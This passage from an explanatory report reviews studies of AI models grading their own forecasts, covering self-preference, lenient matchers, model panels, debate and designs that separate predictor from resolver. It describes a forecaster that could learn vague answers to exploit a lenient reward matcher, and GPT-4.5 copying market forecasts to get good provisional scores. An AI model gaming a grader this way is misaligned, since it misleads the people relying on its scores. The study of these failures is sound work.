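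To compare A and B, people would have to resolve only the questions on which their verdicts differ. When the verdicts match, both models are right or both are wrong, so the question doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. If the verdicts differed on 9% of questions, as they did for the three Gemini agents, the work would shrink to about 350 questions and 76 hours, or somewhat more time because disputed questions take longer. This method wouldn't show how often both models are wrong together.

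### A model that graded its own research forecasts

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, come closest to having a model grade its own forecasts alongside another grader. They gave models the machine-learning papers on a topic up to a certain date and asked them to predict five ideas that researchers would publish next. They did this for 52 topics at 12 dates each, a total of 624 rounds.

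For each idea, a search program picked the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months. A grader then scored each paper from 0 to 3 on three criteria: whether it addressed the same problem, whether it used the same method, and how fully it realised the specific idea. A paper matched if its problem and method scores totalled at least 5 and its specificity score was at least 2. A round counted as a hit if at least one of the five ideas had a match.

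This leaves much to the grader's judgment. One forecast predicted an automated search for conversations that get past a model's safety training, with the attacker planning its tactics. Qwen3.5-9B accepted as a match a paper whose attacker chose among seven known attacks and rejected one whose attacker discovered its own strategies, though a reasonable person could have accepted both.

Two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, graded the same forecasts without being told who had written them. Qwen3.5-9B was also one of the forecasters, so some of the forecasts it graded were its own. The hit rates in the table are averages over five ways of presenting the earlier papers to the forecaster.

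| Forecaster | Graded by GPT-4.1-mini | Graded by Qwen3.5-9B | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 68.6% | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1% | 82.6% | +4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82.4% | 86.0% | +3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5% | 30.3% | −10.2 |

Qwen3.5-9B graded the other three forecasters slightly more generously than GPT-4.1-mini did, but it graded itself ten points more harshly, the reverse of self-preference. It was harsher on itself with all five methods. With the most successful method, in which the forecaster worked from a short summary of the earlier papers, Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell only slightly, from 53.2% under GPT-4.1-mini's grading to 49.8% under its own, while GPT-4.1's rate rose from 75.6% to 82.2%.

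There is little sign of family bias either. The two older Qwen models gained only one or two points more than GPT-4.1 did from a Qwen grader. They may have had less room to gain, though, because their hit rates with the summary method were already about 95%.

Some of the Qwen grader's verdicts failed for technical reasons, and a failed verdict counts as no match. These failures can't explain why it graded its own forecasts so harshly, because only 20 of its 141,850 verdicts on them failed. Failures matter more for another forecaster, which Li and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-7B. Its hit rate was 54.5% under GPT-4.1-mini and 29.6% under the Qwen grader. Every Qwen verdict failed in 72 of this forecaster's 624 rounds, but those rounds could account for at most 11.5 points of the 25-point gap.

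Whether Qwen3.5-9B seems harsh or lenient when grading its own forecasts also depends on the threshold. When Li and colleagues required the top score for specificity, the model's hit rate with the summary method fell to 5.0% when GPT-4.1-mini graded the forecasts, but only to 19.1% when Qwen3.5-9B did. Qwen3.5-9B seems to give its own forecasts fewer passing scores than GPT-4.1-mini does, but more top scores.

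### Which grader was right?

These results show how far two graders differ, but without an answer key, they don't show which was more accurate. Li and colleagues had people check the Qwen grader twice in an earlier version of the experiment. In the first check, one expert labelled 80 pairs of forecast and paper, then reconsidered the disagreements after reading the model's verdict and reasoning. The expert finally accepted 36 of the 40 matches in the sample.

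In the second check, eight people labelled 340 pairs without seeing any verdicts. From their labels, Li and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the model's matches were real, down from 90% in the first check, where an auditor read the verdict first. Seeing the verdict probably explains part of the difference, but the people and the samples also changed.

The 46% is uncertain because the eight people hardly agreed with one another. On the pairs that several of them labelled, their agreement was 0.135, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They had shorter instructions than the model, which may explain some of the disagreement. But if people can't agree on whether a paper realises an idea, even a fair grader has no clear standard to meet.

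Broad forecasts also did better. GPT-4.1-mini rated the breadth of 832 forecasts without seeing any later papers. Of the narrowest forecasts, 20.5% had a match, compared with 40.6% of the broadest. The Qwen2.5 models' forecasts were much broader than GPT-4.1's, which may partly explain why these small models beat it.

A grader that gives higher scores to broad forecasts and also writes them can seem to favour itself, as can one that gives higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers and writes that way. A stricter threshold won't reliably remove this effect, because a broad idea can still get full marks for specificity if a paper happens to fit it well.

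### Changing one role at a time

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of a model working on its own forecasts from the effect of which model reads them, though in a task other than grading. The paper defines a crux as a factual question on which repeated forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer could have changed the forecast. For example, one crux in forecasting a college basketball game was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game.

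The experiment had three roles:

- The forecaster wrote nine forecasts for each of 59 games, working from scouting reports.
- The predictor, in a narrower sense than elsewhere here, read the same reports and named in advance the questions on which the forecasts would disagree.
- The extractor read the finished forecasts two at a time and listed the questions on which they did disagree.

Reber and colleagues grouped similar questions and counted the groups that contained questions from both lists. In the main run, where gpt-5.4-nano had all three roles, 13.4% of the groups did, compared with the 39.2% expected if the labels were shuffled at random. The model was therefore about 26 points worse than chance at predicting where its own forecasts would split.

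They then tried all eight ways of assigning gpt-5.4-nano and Qwen3-32B to the roles of forecaster, extractor and predictor. The shortfall was about one point smaller when the predictor was also the forecaster, a difference that was statistically significant in only two of six comparisons. It was also about one point smaller when the predictor was the extractor, probably because the same model then worded both lists and similar wording is easier to match. Changing the extractor moved the result by 6 to 14 points. From the same forecasts, gpt-5.4-nano extracted about 160 questions per game and Qwen3-32B only 59.

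The extractor never decided whether a forecast had come true, so this result is not direct evidence about leniency. But as in the picture study by Teja and colleagues, the choice of model to read the finished work mattered far more than whether that model was reading its own work. The small effect of shared wording is also relevant to graders that compare a forecast with a written answer, since the same model may have worded both.

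### Outcomes that a program decides

Resolving a forecast of an experiment's result takes much less judgement, because the result is a number. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked for small follow-up experiments. Each model did this once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. For each of the 415 experiments, the model registered a statistic and a threshold, then gave the probability that the result would pass.

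Another AI system, either Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, wrote and ran the code without seeing the forecast. Kanke then deleted the results, ran the code again on a new machine and compared the resulting number with the registered threshold. No model judged whether the forecast had come true. Of the 407 experiments that produced a number in both runs, 403 had the same outcome both times.

To find mistakes that running the code twice wouldn't reveal, Kanke used three models as auditors, Grok 4.7 and the two that had written the code. They judged whether each experiment followed its registration and produced valid evidence. In a test on ten experiments, another model planted one defect in a copy of each. The auditors' majority vote flagged eight of the ten copies and none of the originals.

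They agreed poorly, however, on whether the code followed the registration, with scores between 0.09 and 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They judged 18% of the experiments coded by Claude Opus 5.5 to be unsound, against 3% of those coded by GPT-6.1 Sol. Which model wrote the code may therefore have changed some outcomes, although each model coded different papers.

Some self-grading may remain in the code. In 58 of the 412 completed experiments, another copy of the model that proposed the experiment wrote the code. If the two copies shared a misconception, the code could confirm a forecast that correct code would have contradicted. Because the programmers alternated between papers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each coded some of their own experiments, and the other model coded the rest. Comparing each model's forecast scores on these two groups would be a quick first check,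 though a rough one because there are so few papers.

Kanke also compared each designer's forecasts with those of an outside reader, a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the registrations. The last column shows whether the designer's probabilities were higher or lower than the rate at which its registered outcomes occurred.

| Model | Outcomes that occurred | Designer's Brier score | Outside reader's Brier score | Designer's probabilities |
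|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.117 | Too high |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.164 | Too high |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.247 | Too high |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.214 | Too high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.203 | Too low |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.241 | Too low |

The designers averaged 0.192, which was 0.006 better than the outside readers, and the difference could be chance. Both did better than the 0.240 from forecasting every experiment at the average success rate on the other papers. So the designers' reading and literature search gave them no clear advantage, and not all of them were overconfident.

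The outside readers also forecast the experiments of the other five models. Their average score, calculated from the published scores, was 0.198 on experiments by their own model and 0.191 on the rest, so they were no better at forecasting their own model's experiments. This agrees with the tiny advantage that Reber and colleagues found, though both results concern forecasting rather than grading.

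When a program decides the outcome, choosing the threshold still takes judgement, and here the forecaster chose it. Four of the proposals for one paper tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three reviewing models classed all four results as support for the idea, but only three of the proposals passed. Those three had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points, and the fourth had set it at 8.

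GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol also set stricter tests in general, usually requiring one end of a confidence interval, rather than the estimate itself, to clear the threshold. The outcomes they registered occurred in 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for the two Claude models. A forecaster's success rate on questions it wrote itself therefore shows little about the forecaster unless someone also checks how hard the questions were.

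### Graders that train forecasters

If a grader's verdicts are used for training, its mistakes can change what the forecaster writes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions that call for a name or other short answer. One sample question is who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and the recorded answer is Yulia Svyrydenko. The forecaster gives one answer and the probability q that it is right. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, acts as the matcher and decides whether that answer means the same as the recorded one.

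The forecaster's reward depends on that verdict:

- if the matcher accepts the answer, 1 + [1 − (1 − q)²]
- if it rejects the answer, −q²

An answer given with 30% confidence earns 1 + 0.51 = 1.51 if it matches and loses 0.09 if it doesn't. The 0.51 and the 0.09 penalty come from the Brier score, reversed so that higher is better. The 1 is a bonus for being right.

The bonus was added because models trained on the Brier part alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. If an answer has probability p of passing and the model accurately reports its confidence as q = p, the Brier part averages p². A guess with a 10% chance of passing therefore gets an average reward of 0.01, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. The bonus raises the average reward to p + p², or 0.11 for the same guess. With the bonus, models answered "Unknown" about 4% of the time.

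That formula also implies that a lenient matcher would teach the forecaster to give vague answers. The reward grows with p, the chance that the matcher accepts the answer, whether or not the answer is good. Suppose the forecaster's best guess for prime minister has a 30% chance of being right. It could instead write "a senior member of the current government", which is, say, 90% likely to be true but doesn't answer the question. A strict matcher would always reject this answer, but a lenient one that accepts it half the time when it is true would give it a 45% chance of passing.

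| Answer | Chance of passing | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best single name | 30% | 0.39 |
| True but vague description, lenient matcher | 45% | 0.65 |
| Two names with chances of 30% and 25%, lenient matcher | 55% | 0.85 |

The last row assumes that the matcher accepts any answer containing the right name. In this example, the vague description scores better than the single name if the matcher accepts more than a third of true descriptions like it. Training would also teach the forecaster to give the description a 45% probability, because that is how often the matcher accepts it. The forecaster would then look well calibrated to anyone using the same matcher.

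Random matching errors don't have this effect, since the forecaster can't learn to produce them. The harmful errors are those on a recognisable kind of answer. They can be rare before training and common afterwards, so an audit of the matcher on the untrained model's answers could miss them.

Chandak and colleagues told the matcher to be strict but to allow common aliases, and most of the recorded answers are one to three words long. They graded the final tests with a different model, Llama-4-Scout, in case the forecaster had learned to exploit the training matcher. The two graders agreed on about 97% of answers, and manual checks found at least 95% of the gradings accurate. Agreement was far higher than on research ideas, as one would expect when the task is to compare names.

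Those audit figures don't separate wrong answers that passed from right answers that failed, so they don't measure leniency. The remaining errors are also large enough to affect results. In one comparison, training on 20,000 of these open-ended questions raised accuracy on a set of validation questions from 19.3% to 22.4%. A matcher that was equally lenient before and after training would raise both figures and leave the gain about right, but one that became more lenient as the answers changed could produce a gain of that size by itself.

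I doubt that this explains the main results. The trained model also improved on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, which need no matcher. (Its training did include 2,000 questions of that kind, scored with the plain Brier score.)

The recorded answers also came from AI. DeepSeek-v3 wrote the training questions and took their answers from news articles. As a check, Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the questions together with the articles, and it reached the recorded answer 95% of the time. For the final test, they dropped the 15% of questions that Grok 4.1 Fast couldn't answer correctly with a search tool, then later filtered the rest by hand, leaving 302. The Grok step removes questions with wrong or missing answers, but also sound questions that are hard to look up, where an AI resolver is most likely to make mistakes.

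## Designs that separate the predictor from the resolver

Ways of keeping a model from grading its own forecasts range from opening a new conversation, which takes almost no effort, to paying a person to check, which is expensive. The table lists the main designs, roughly in order of how far they separate the resolver from the predictor.

| Design | What it removes | What it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
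| Fresh context | Self-attribution bias | Mistakes the model repeats, general leniency | Almost nothing |
| Hidden forecast | The pull of the number, or of a label such as "your forecast" | False beliefs the resolver shares with the predictor | Almost nothing for yes-or-no questions |
| Another model family | Self-preference, most family bias | Mistakes that most models make, the new resolver's own leniency | A second model's fees |
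| Panel of unrelated models | Mistakes that only one member makes | Mistakes that most members make | Several models' fees |
| Outcome from data or code | Most of the judgement about what happened | Faults in the data, the code or the question | Many questions don't qualify |
| Human audit | Mistakes the person catches | Mistakes outside the sample, or that the person shares | About 13 minutes a question |

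A design further down the table doesn't automatically include the ones above it. For example, a resolver from another model family may still have access to the forecast unless someone hides it.

### Same model, less information

Grading in a fresh context is worth doing every time, because it takes no extra effort and clearly helped when Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own patches. But it doesn't make a weak grader accurate. On the harder patches Kaddour and colleagues used, reviewers in a fresh context could barely tell working code from broken code.

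Hiding the forecast from the resolver is easy for a yes-or-no question. If the question asks for a name, one model can look up the right name without seeing the forecast, and a second model can check whether the two names match. A grader has to see a code patch to grade it, though, and rewording the work only partly disguises its author.

### A different model

A resolver from a different model family than the predictor isn't grading its own work, provided that neither model was trained on the other's outputs. It may still grade less accurately than the predictor would. In the code tests run by Pombal and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B showed no self-preference, but it passed so much failing code that it could well grade GPT-5's code less accurately than GPT-5 itself. It makes sense to test a candidate resolver on questions with known outcomes first, and then to check that it is independent of the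 predictor.

### Three models on 1,189 questions

Kota tested whether a panel of models resolves questions better than a single model. The questions came from the betting site Kalshi and all closed after the start of May 2025. Kalshi's resolutions served as the answer key. For each question, a search engine collected up to ten sources dated no later than one day after the resolution. Three models read the same sources, and each answered yes or no and gave a confidence between 0 and 1.

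The three models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B, and an OpenAI model identified in the paper's text as GPT-5 Nano but in its results tables as GPT-4o. All three are well behind current models, so the accuracy figures are probably low by today's standards.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Answering no every time | 59.0% |
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
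| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 83.43% |
| Vote after a debate | 76.11% |

The weighted vote got about 12 more questions right than DeepSeek. Kota calls this a significant improvement, but the published significance tests don't compare those two methods. The 1,189 questions came from 703 separate markets, so they provide less evidence than 1,189 independent questions would. The safest reading is that the panel did about as well as its best member.

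That is still useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which member is best. On election questions, however, the best single model got 95.0% right and the weighted vote got 91.3%, because two wrong models sometimes outvoted the one that was right.

### Why a third opinion added so little

If three models each got 18% of questions wrong and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority vote would be right about 91% of the time. All three would be wrong on about 0.6% of questions, or 7 out of 1,189. In Kota's study, all three were wrong on 114.

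The error correlations explain the difference. A correlation of 0 means that one model's mistakes say nothing about another's, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same questions. The three pairs of models had correlations of 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69. If two models have the same error rate e and a correlation of r, the chance that both are wrong is

e² + r × e(1 − e).

With e at 18%, this gives 3.2% if mistakes are unrelated and 12.1% if their correlation is 0.6. Voting cannot correct an answer that all three models get wrong, so even a method that always picked the right side when they split would have reached only 90.4%.

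Some of the overlap came from the shared sources. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. He did, but none of the ten sources mentioned him, and all three models answered no. On a question about the S&P 500 share index, every source was a forecast published before the period in question, and the models again answered no. Models that run their own searches might share fewer mistakes of this kind. Kota gave all three models the same sources to isolate their reasoning, so the study can't show how many fewer.

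Separate searches wouldn't have fixed every case. Another question asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The sources implied cuts of roughly $825 billion. All three models worked this out but answered no because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

In all three examples, the models treated missing confirmation as a no. Bosse and colleagues found the same tendency in their Gemini resolver.

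### What went wrong in the debate

In the debate version, each model answered alone, read the other two models' answers and reasoning, and could then change its own answer. The final vote was about seven points less accurate than the votes without a debate. Kota attributes the drop to persuasion, where a model that was right changes its answer after reading a fluent argument from a model that is confidently wrong. This explanation is plausible for questions with ambiguous evidence, because nobody can check an interpretation line by line as they could a calculation.

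Persuasion hurt the OpenAI model, which changed 26 right answers to wrong ones and only 16 wrong answers to right ones. But DeepSeek gained six correct answers overall and Llama gained two. Of the 3,567 individual answers, the models changed just 88, with 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. The debate therefore led to a net loss of two correct answers, which can't explain a drop of seven points.

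Most of the drop in accuracy was there before the debate started. With the 88 changes undone, the three models were 75% to 76% accurate in the first round, compared with 81% to 82% when they worked alone on the same questions. The first-round prompt was worded differently, telling the models to use "only" the evidence provided, which may have made them answer "no" more often when the sources were thin. The paper doesn't test this.

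The experiment gives little reason to think that debate makes resolvers much worse, but it gives no reason to use debate either. When models that disagreed at first came to agree through debate, they were right only 57% of the time, so their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### Sending the doubtful cases to a person

The panel was more useful for flagging doubtful questions than for deciding answers by vote. Kota sorted the questions by whether the three models had agreed without debate and whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91.

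| | Higher confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 97.87% right (563 questions) | 75.42% right (415 questions) |
| Two against one | 56.52% right (46 questions) | 58.18% right (165 questions) |

A platform could resolve the questions in the top left cell automatically and leave the other 626 to people. The automatic verdicts would cover 47% of the questions, and about 12 of those verdicts would be wrong. At the 13 minutes per question that Bosse and colleagues measured, the human work would take about 136 hours, compared with 258 hours for the whole set. If the people made no mistakes, overall accuracy would be 99%.

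Agreement alone is a much weaker filter. Settling every unanimous question would cover 82% of the set at 88.34% accuracy and would accept all 114 shared mistakes. Adding the confidence test helps a great deal, but Kota set the cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same questions. Different models or a different prompt would need a new cut-off.

The models also had to answer yes or no, even when the sources couldn't settle the question. Kota suggests letting them abstain. Some unanimous mistakes might then have become abstentions and gone to a person.

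None of this measures self-preference, because none of the three models had forecast the questions. If one had, the 12 confident mistakes would be the most worrying, because they would be on questions where the forecaster and both other models agreed, and nobody would check them again.

### Two graders for an economics exam

High agreement between unrelated graders does not prove that the grades are right. In *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), 38 models answered 60 graduate-level economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage added to the text. xAI's Grok 4.3 was the main grader, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded a sample. Both graders had the correct answer and a worked solution, and neither was one of the models tested.

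The two graders gave the same verdict on 97.6% of 2,634 answers. If each had passed answers at random, at the same rate as it actually did, they would have agreed about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement.

On each of the other 62 answers, exactly one grader was wrong, so the two graders' error rates average at least 1.2%. The true average could be much higher, because an answer that both graders wrongly pass counts as agreement. The three models in Kota's study all agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on 12% of them.

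Graders are much less likely to share mistakes on the exam than in forecasting because the exam has an answer key, so the 97.6% is fairly reassuring there. The main result also held under both graders. The irrelevant passage cut accuracy by 15.0 percentage points under Grok's verdicts and 15.2 under Gemini's.

In 56 of the 62 disagreements, Gemini passed an answer that Grok failed. Gemini may be too lenient or Grok too strict, and the counts aren't enough to tell which. Family bias is also possible, since other Grok and Gemini models took the exam. Akimitsu doesn't break the disagreements down by which model wrote the answer. If Gemini models had written far more than their share of those 56 answers, family bias would be a likely explanation.

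### Outcomes that no model decides

A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing its forecaster only on questions that an outside source will resolve. ForecastBench, a public test of forecasting ability, does this with two kinds of question (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024). For the first, a program fills in a template from a regularly updated dataset and later reads the outcome from the same dataset. An example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. The second kind comes from forecasting and betting sites, and ForecastBench adopts whatever resolution the site announces.

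Each round of the test now has 250 questions of each kind, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger). One dataset question was whether Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular swimming record a month later. A program can settle that by checking a Wikipedia table.

Separation can also fail when the forecaster sees what the grader will use. Some market questions stay open for years, so the original design gave them provisional scores based on the squared distance between the forecast and the site's latest crowd forecast. In one version of the test, the prompt also showed models an earlier market forecast. GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. A copied forecast gets a very good provisional score before the outcome is known. Bastani and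 colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for models that don't see the market forecasts.

Metaculus kept forecasters separate in its tournament for the second quarter of 2025. The bots only submitted probabilities, and each question was open to them for two hours. Ten professional forecasters answered a random subset of the questions in a private tournament, so the bots couldn't copy them. Metaculus annulled four of the 100 questions it gave the professionals, which is close to the rate Bosse and colleagues estimated for their own question set.

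Testing models on past events is faster than waiting for new ones. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is an environment built from 1,568 settled Polymarket questions and 18.8 million dated news articles. A model forecasts each question at several past dates and can search only the articles published by each date. The environment keeps the recorded outcome hidden from the model and scores each forecast against it immediately. The main risk is that a newer model may have learned the outcome in training, which is partly why Karger and colleagues chose questions that were still open.

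In all three cases the forecaster has no say in the verdict, but the verdict can still be wrong. If a dataset is revised, ForecastBench changes the outcome to match the latest figures. Anyone who uses Polymarket's resolutions also adopts its mistakes, such as counting the minerals deal as agreed.

The larger drawback is that questions with clean outcomes are an unusual sample. ForecastBench's datasets cover conflict events, economic statistics, share prices and some facts from Wikipedia. None of them could resolve a question that depends on interpretation, such as whether a president's outfit counted as a suit. Ye and colleagues kept only questions that ran for more than a week, traded steadily and had enough news coverage to support an informed forecast. Those filters suit their purpose, but they remove questions about obscure official actions, where a resolver is most likely to treat a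 lack of reports as evidence that the action didn't happen.

A resolver's measured accuracy can depend heavily on the questions used to test it. The weighted vote in Kota's study was right on 93% of financial questions but 58% of questions about companies, so testing it only on financial questions would make it look more reliable on company questions than it was.

### Paying forecasters without an outcome

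Some questions have no observable outcome, such as what would have happened under a policy that a government rejected. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a way to pay forecasters on such questions without using a resolver.

Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the outcome. If the previous forecast was q₀, a forecaster who changed it to q receives

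r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)),

where r is the last forecast. Suppose the previous forecast was 50% and someone raises it to 70%. If the market closes at 80%, that person earns 0.17 units. If it closes at 40%, the person loses 0.17. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing.

The last forecaster has seen everything the earlier ones revealed, plus some newer information, so the last forecast is the best available substitute for the truth. An early forecaster could try to mislead the last one, but the information that arrives in between weakens the effect. Too little new information arrives after the final few forecasts for this to work, so those forecasters get a flat fee. Because the market closes at random, nobody knows in advance who they will be. If the organiser wants an average of 20 scored forecasts and five flat fees, the chance of closing after each forecast should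 be 1 in 25.

Under this scheme it pays to be honest as long as everyone else is, but the proof needs five assumptions:

- Forecasters are perfectly rational, care only about their average payment and know this about one another.
- They all start from the same beliefs about how likely the event is and how informative each person's evidence is.
- Different private evidence always leads to a different forecast, so that others can work out what a forecaster knew.
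- Once the true outcome is given, one forecaster's evidence says nothing about another's.
- Every forecaster's evidence is worth something, and nobody's is close to decisive.

The fourth assumption is a serious problem for language models. It requires that, among questions where the true answer is no, one model's tendency towards yes is unrelated to another's. The error correlations in Kota's study suggest otherwise, and copies of a single model would violate the assumption even more. If the forecasters share a false belief, the last one probably holds it too, so the market would pay the others for the same shared mistakes that make self-grading unreliable.

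Srinivasan and colleagues also show that outcomes other than honesty can be stable. Everyone could give the same forecast regardless of their evidence, though they would then earn nothing. Everyone could also swap the meanings of yes and no. Srinivasan and colleagues report no experiment, but they call running one the most important next step.

Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. He found only sparse, weak evidence that they work, partly because participants struggle to understand the schemes. He advises against using them when the truth is available, because scoring a forecast directly against the outcome rewards honesty regardless of what other forecasters do.

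Lehmann also notes that direct scoring keeps this incentive even if the organiser checks only some of the questions, as long as each has a chance of being checked. A developer who can't afford to have people resolve 50,000 training questions for an AI forecaster could therefore pick a few hundred at random, have people resolve those, and reward the model on them alone. The model would get less feedback but would have no AI resolver to exploit.

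### A protocol for 200 forecasts

A developer who wants to use a model's own verdicts and check how reliable they are could combine several of these designs.

1. Before any forecast, someone other than the predictor writes the criteria, source, deadline and annulment rule for each question and publishes a time-stamped copy. The same document names the resolvers, their prompts and the day they will run.
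2. The predictor gives its 200 probabilities, and the developer stores them in a separate time-stamped file.
3. After the deadline, the predictor's own model resolves all 200 questions, each in a fresh context. A model from an unrelated family does the same. Each runs its own searches, can't see the probabilities, and may answer yes, no or annul. It also has to quote the passage that settled the question.
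4. A person resolves every question on which the two models disagree, plus 50 chosen at random from the rest. The person works from one shuffled list, without any verdicts or forecasts.
5. The developer publishes two Brier scores. The self-graded score uses only the verdicts of the predictor's own model. The independent score uses the second model's verdicts, except where the person has replaced them.

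The person shouldn't see the models' verdicts, because people may defer to them. The expert in the first check by Li and colleagues probably did so to some extent.

Suppose the two models disagree on 20 questions. The person then has 70 questions to resolve, which takes about 15 hours, or more if the disputed ones are hard. Say the person finds that the predictor's own model was wrong on 13 of the 20, with nine false yeses and four false noes. If every forecast was 80%, each false yes improves the score by 0.60 and each false no worsens it by the same amount. If the random sample turns up no further mistakes, the self-graded score is better than the independent one by

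(9 − 4) × 0.60 / 200 = 0.015.

Both scores cover the same 200 forecasts, so luck in how the events turned out doesn't affect this comparison. Luck matters a lot when either score is read alone. For a well-calibrated forecaster that gives 80% every time, chance typically moves the mean score on 200 questions by about 0.017.

A gap of 0.015 wouldn't yet prove self-preference. The unrelated model's mistakes on the other seven disputed questions serve as a control. If five of those seven were also false yeses, then both models lean towards yes on this set, and the predictor's own model isn't favoring its own forecasts.

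### What an audit of 50 can show

The 180 questions on which both models agree are harder to judge, because both may be wrong. The 50 random checks give only a rough estimate. The table assumes the person is always right and corrects any mistakes they find. The last column assumes the worst case, in which every remaining mistake is a false yes on an 80% forecast.

| Mistakes found in 50 | Mistakes that could remain (95% range) | Largest effect on the mean Brier score |
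|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0 to 15 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0 to 20 | 0.060 |

An audit of 50 agreed questions would expose a resolver that gets 15% of such questions wrong, but it can't settle a close ranking. Even if the audit finds no mistakes, an error of 0.030 is still possible, which is twice the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in the study by Bosse and colleagues.

To limit the worst case to 0.015, the person would have to check about 82 of the 180 and find no errors. It may be simpler to have the person resolve all 200 questions, which would take about 43 hours. Sampling makes more sense for large sets, because about 146 checks that find no errors are enough for the same guarantee, however many questions there are. Those checks would take roughly 32 hours, compared with about 325 hours to resolve a set of 1,499 questions by hand.
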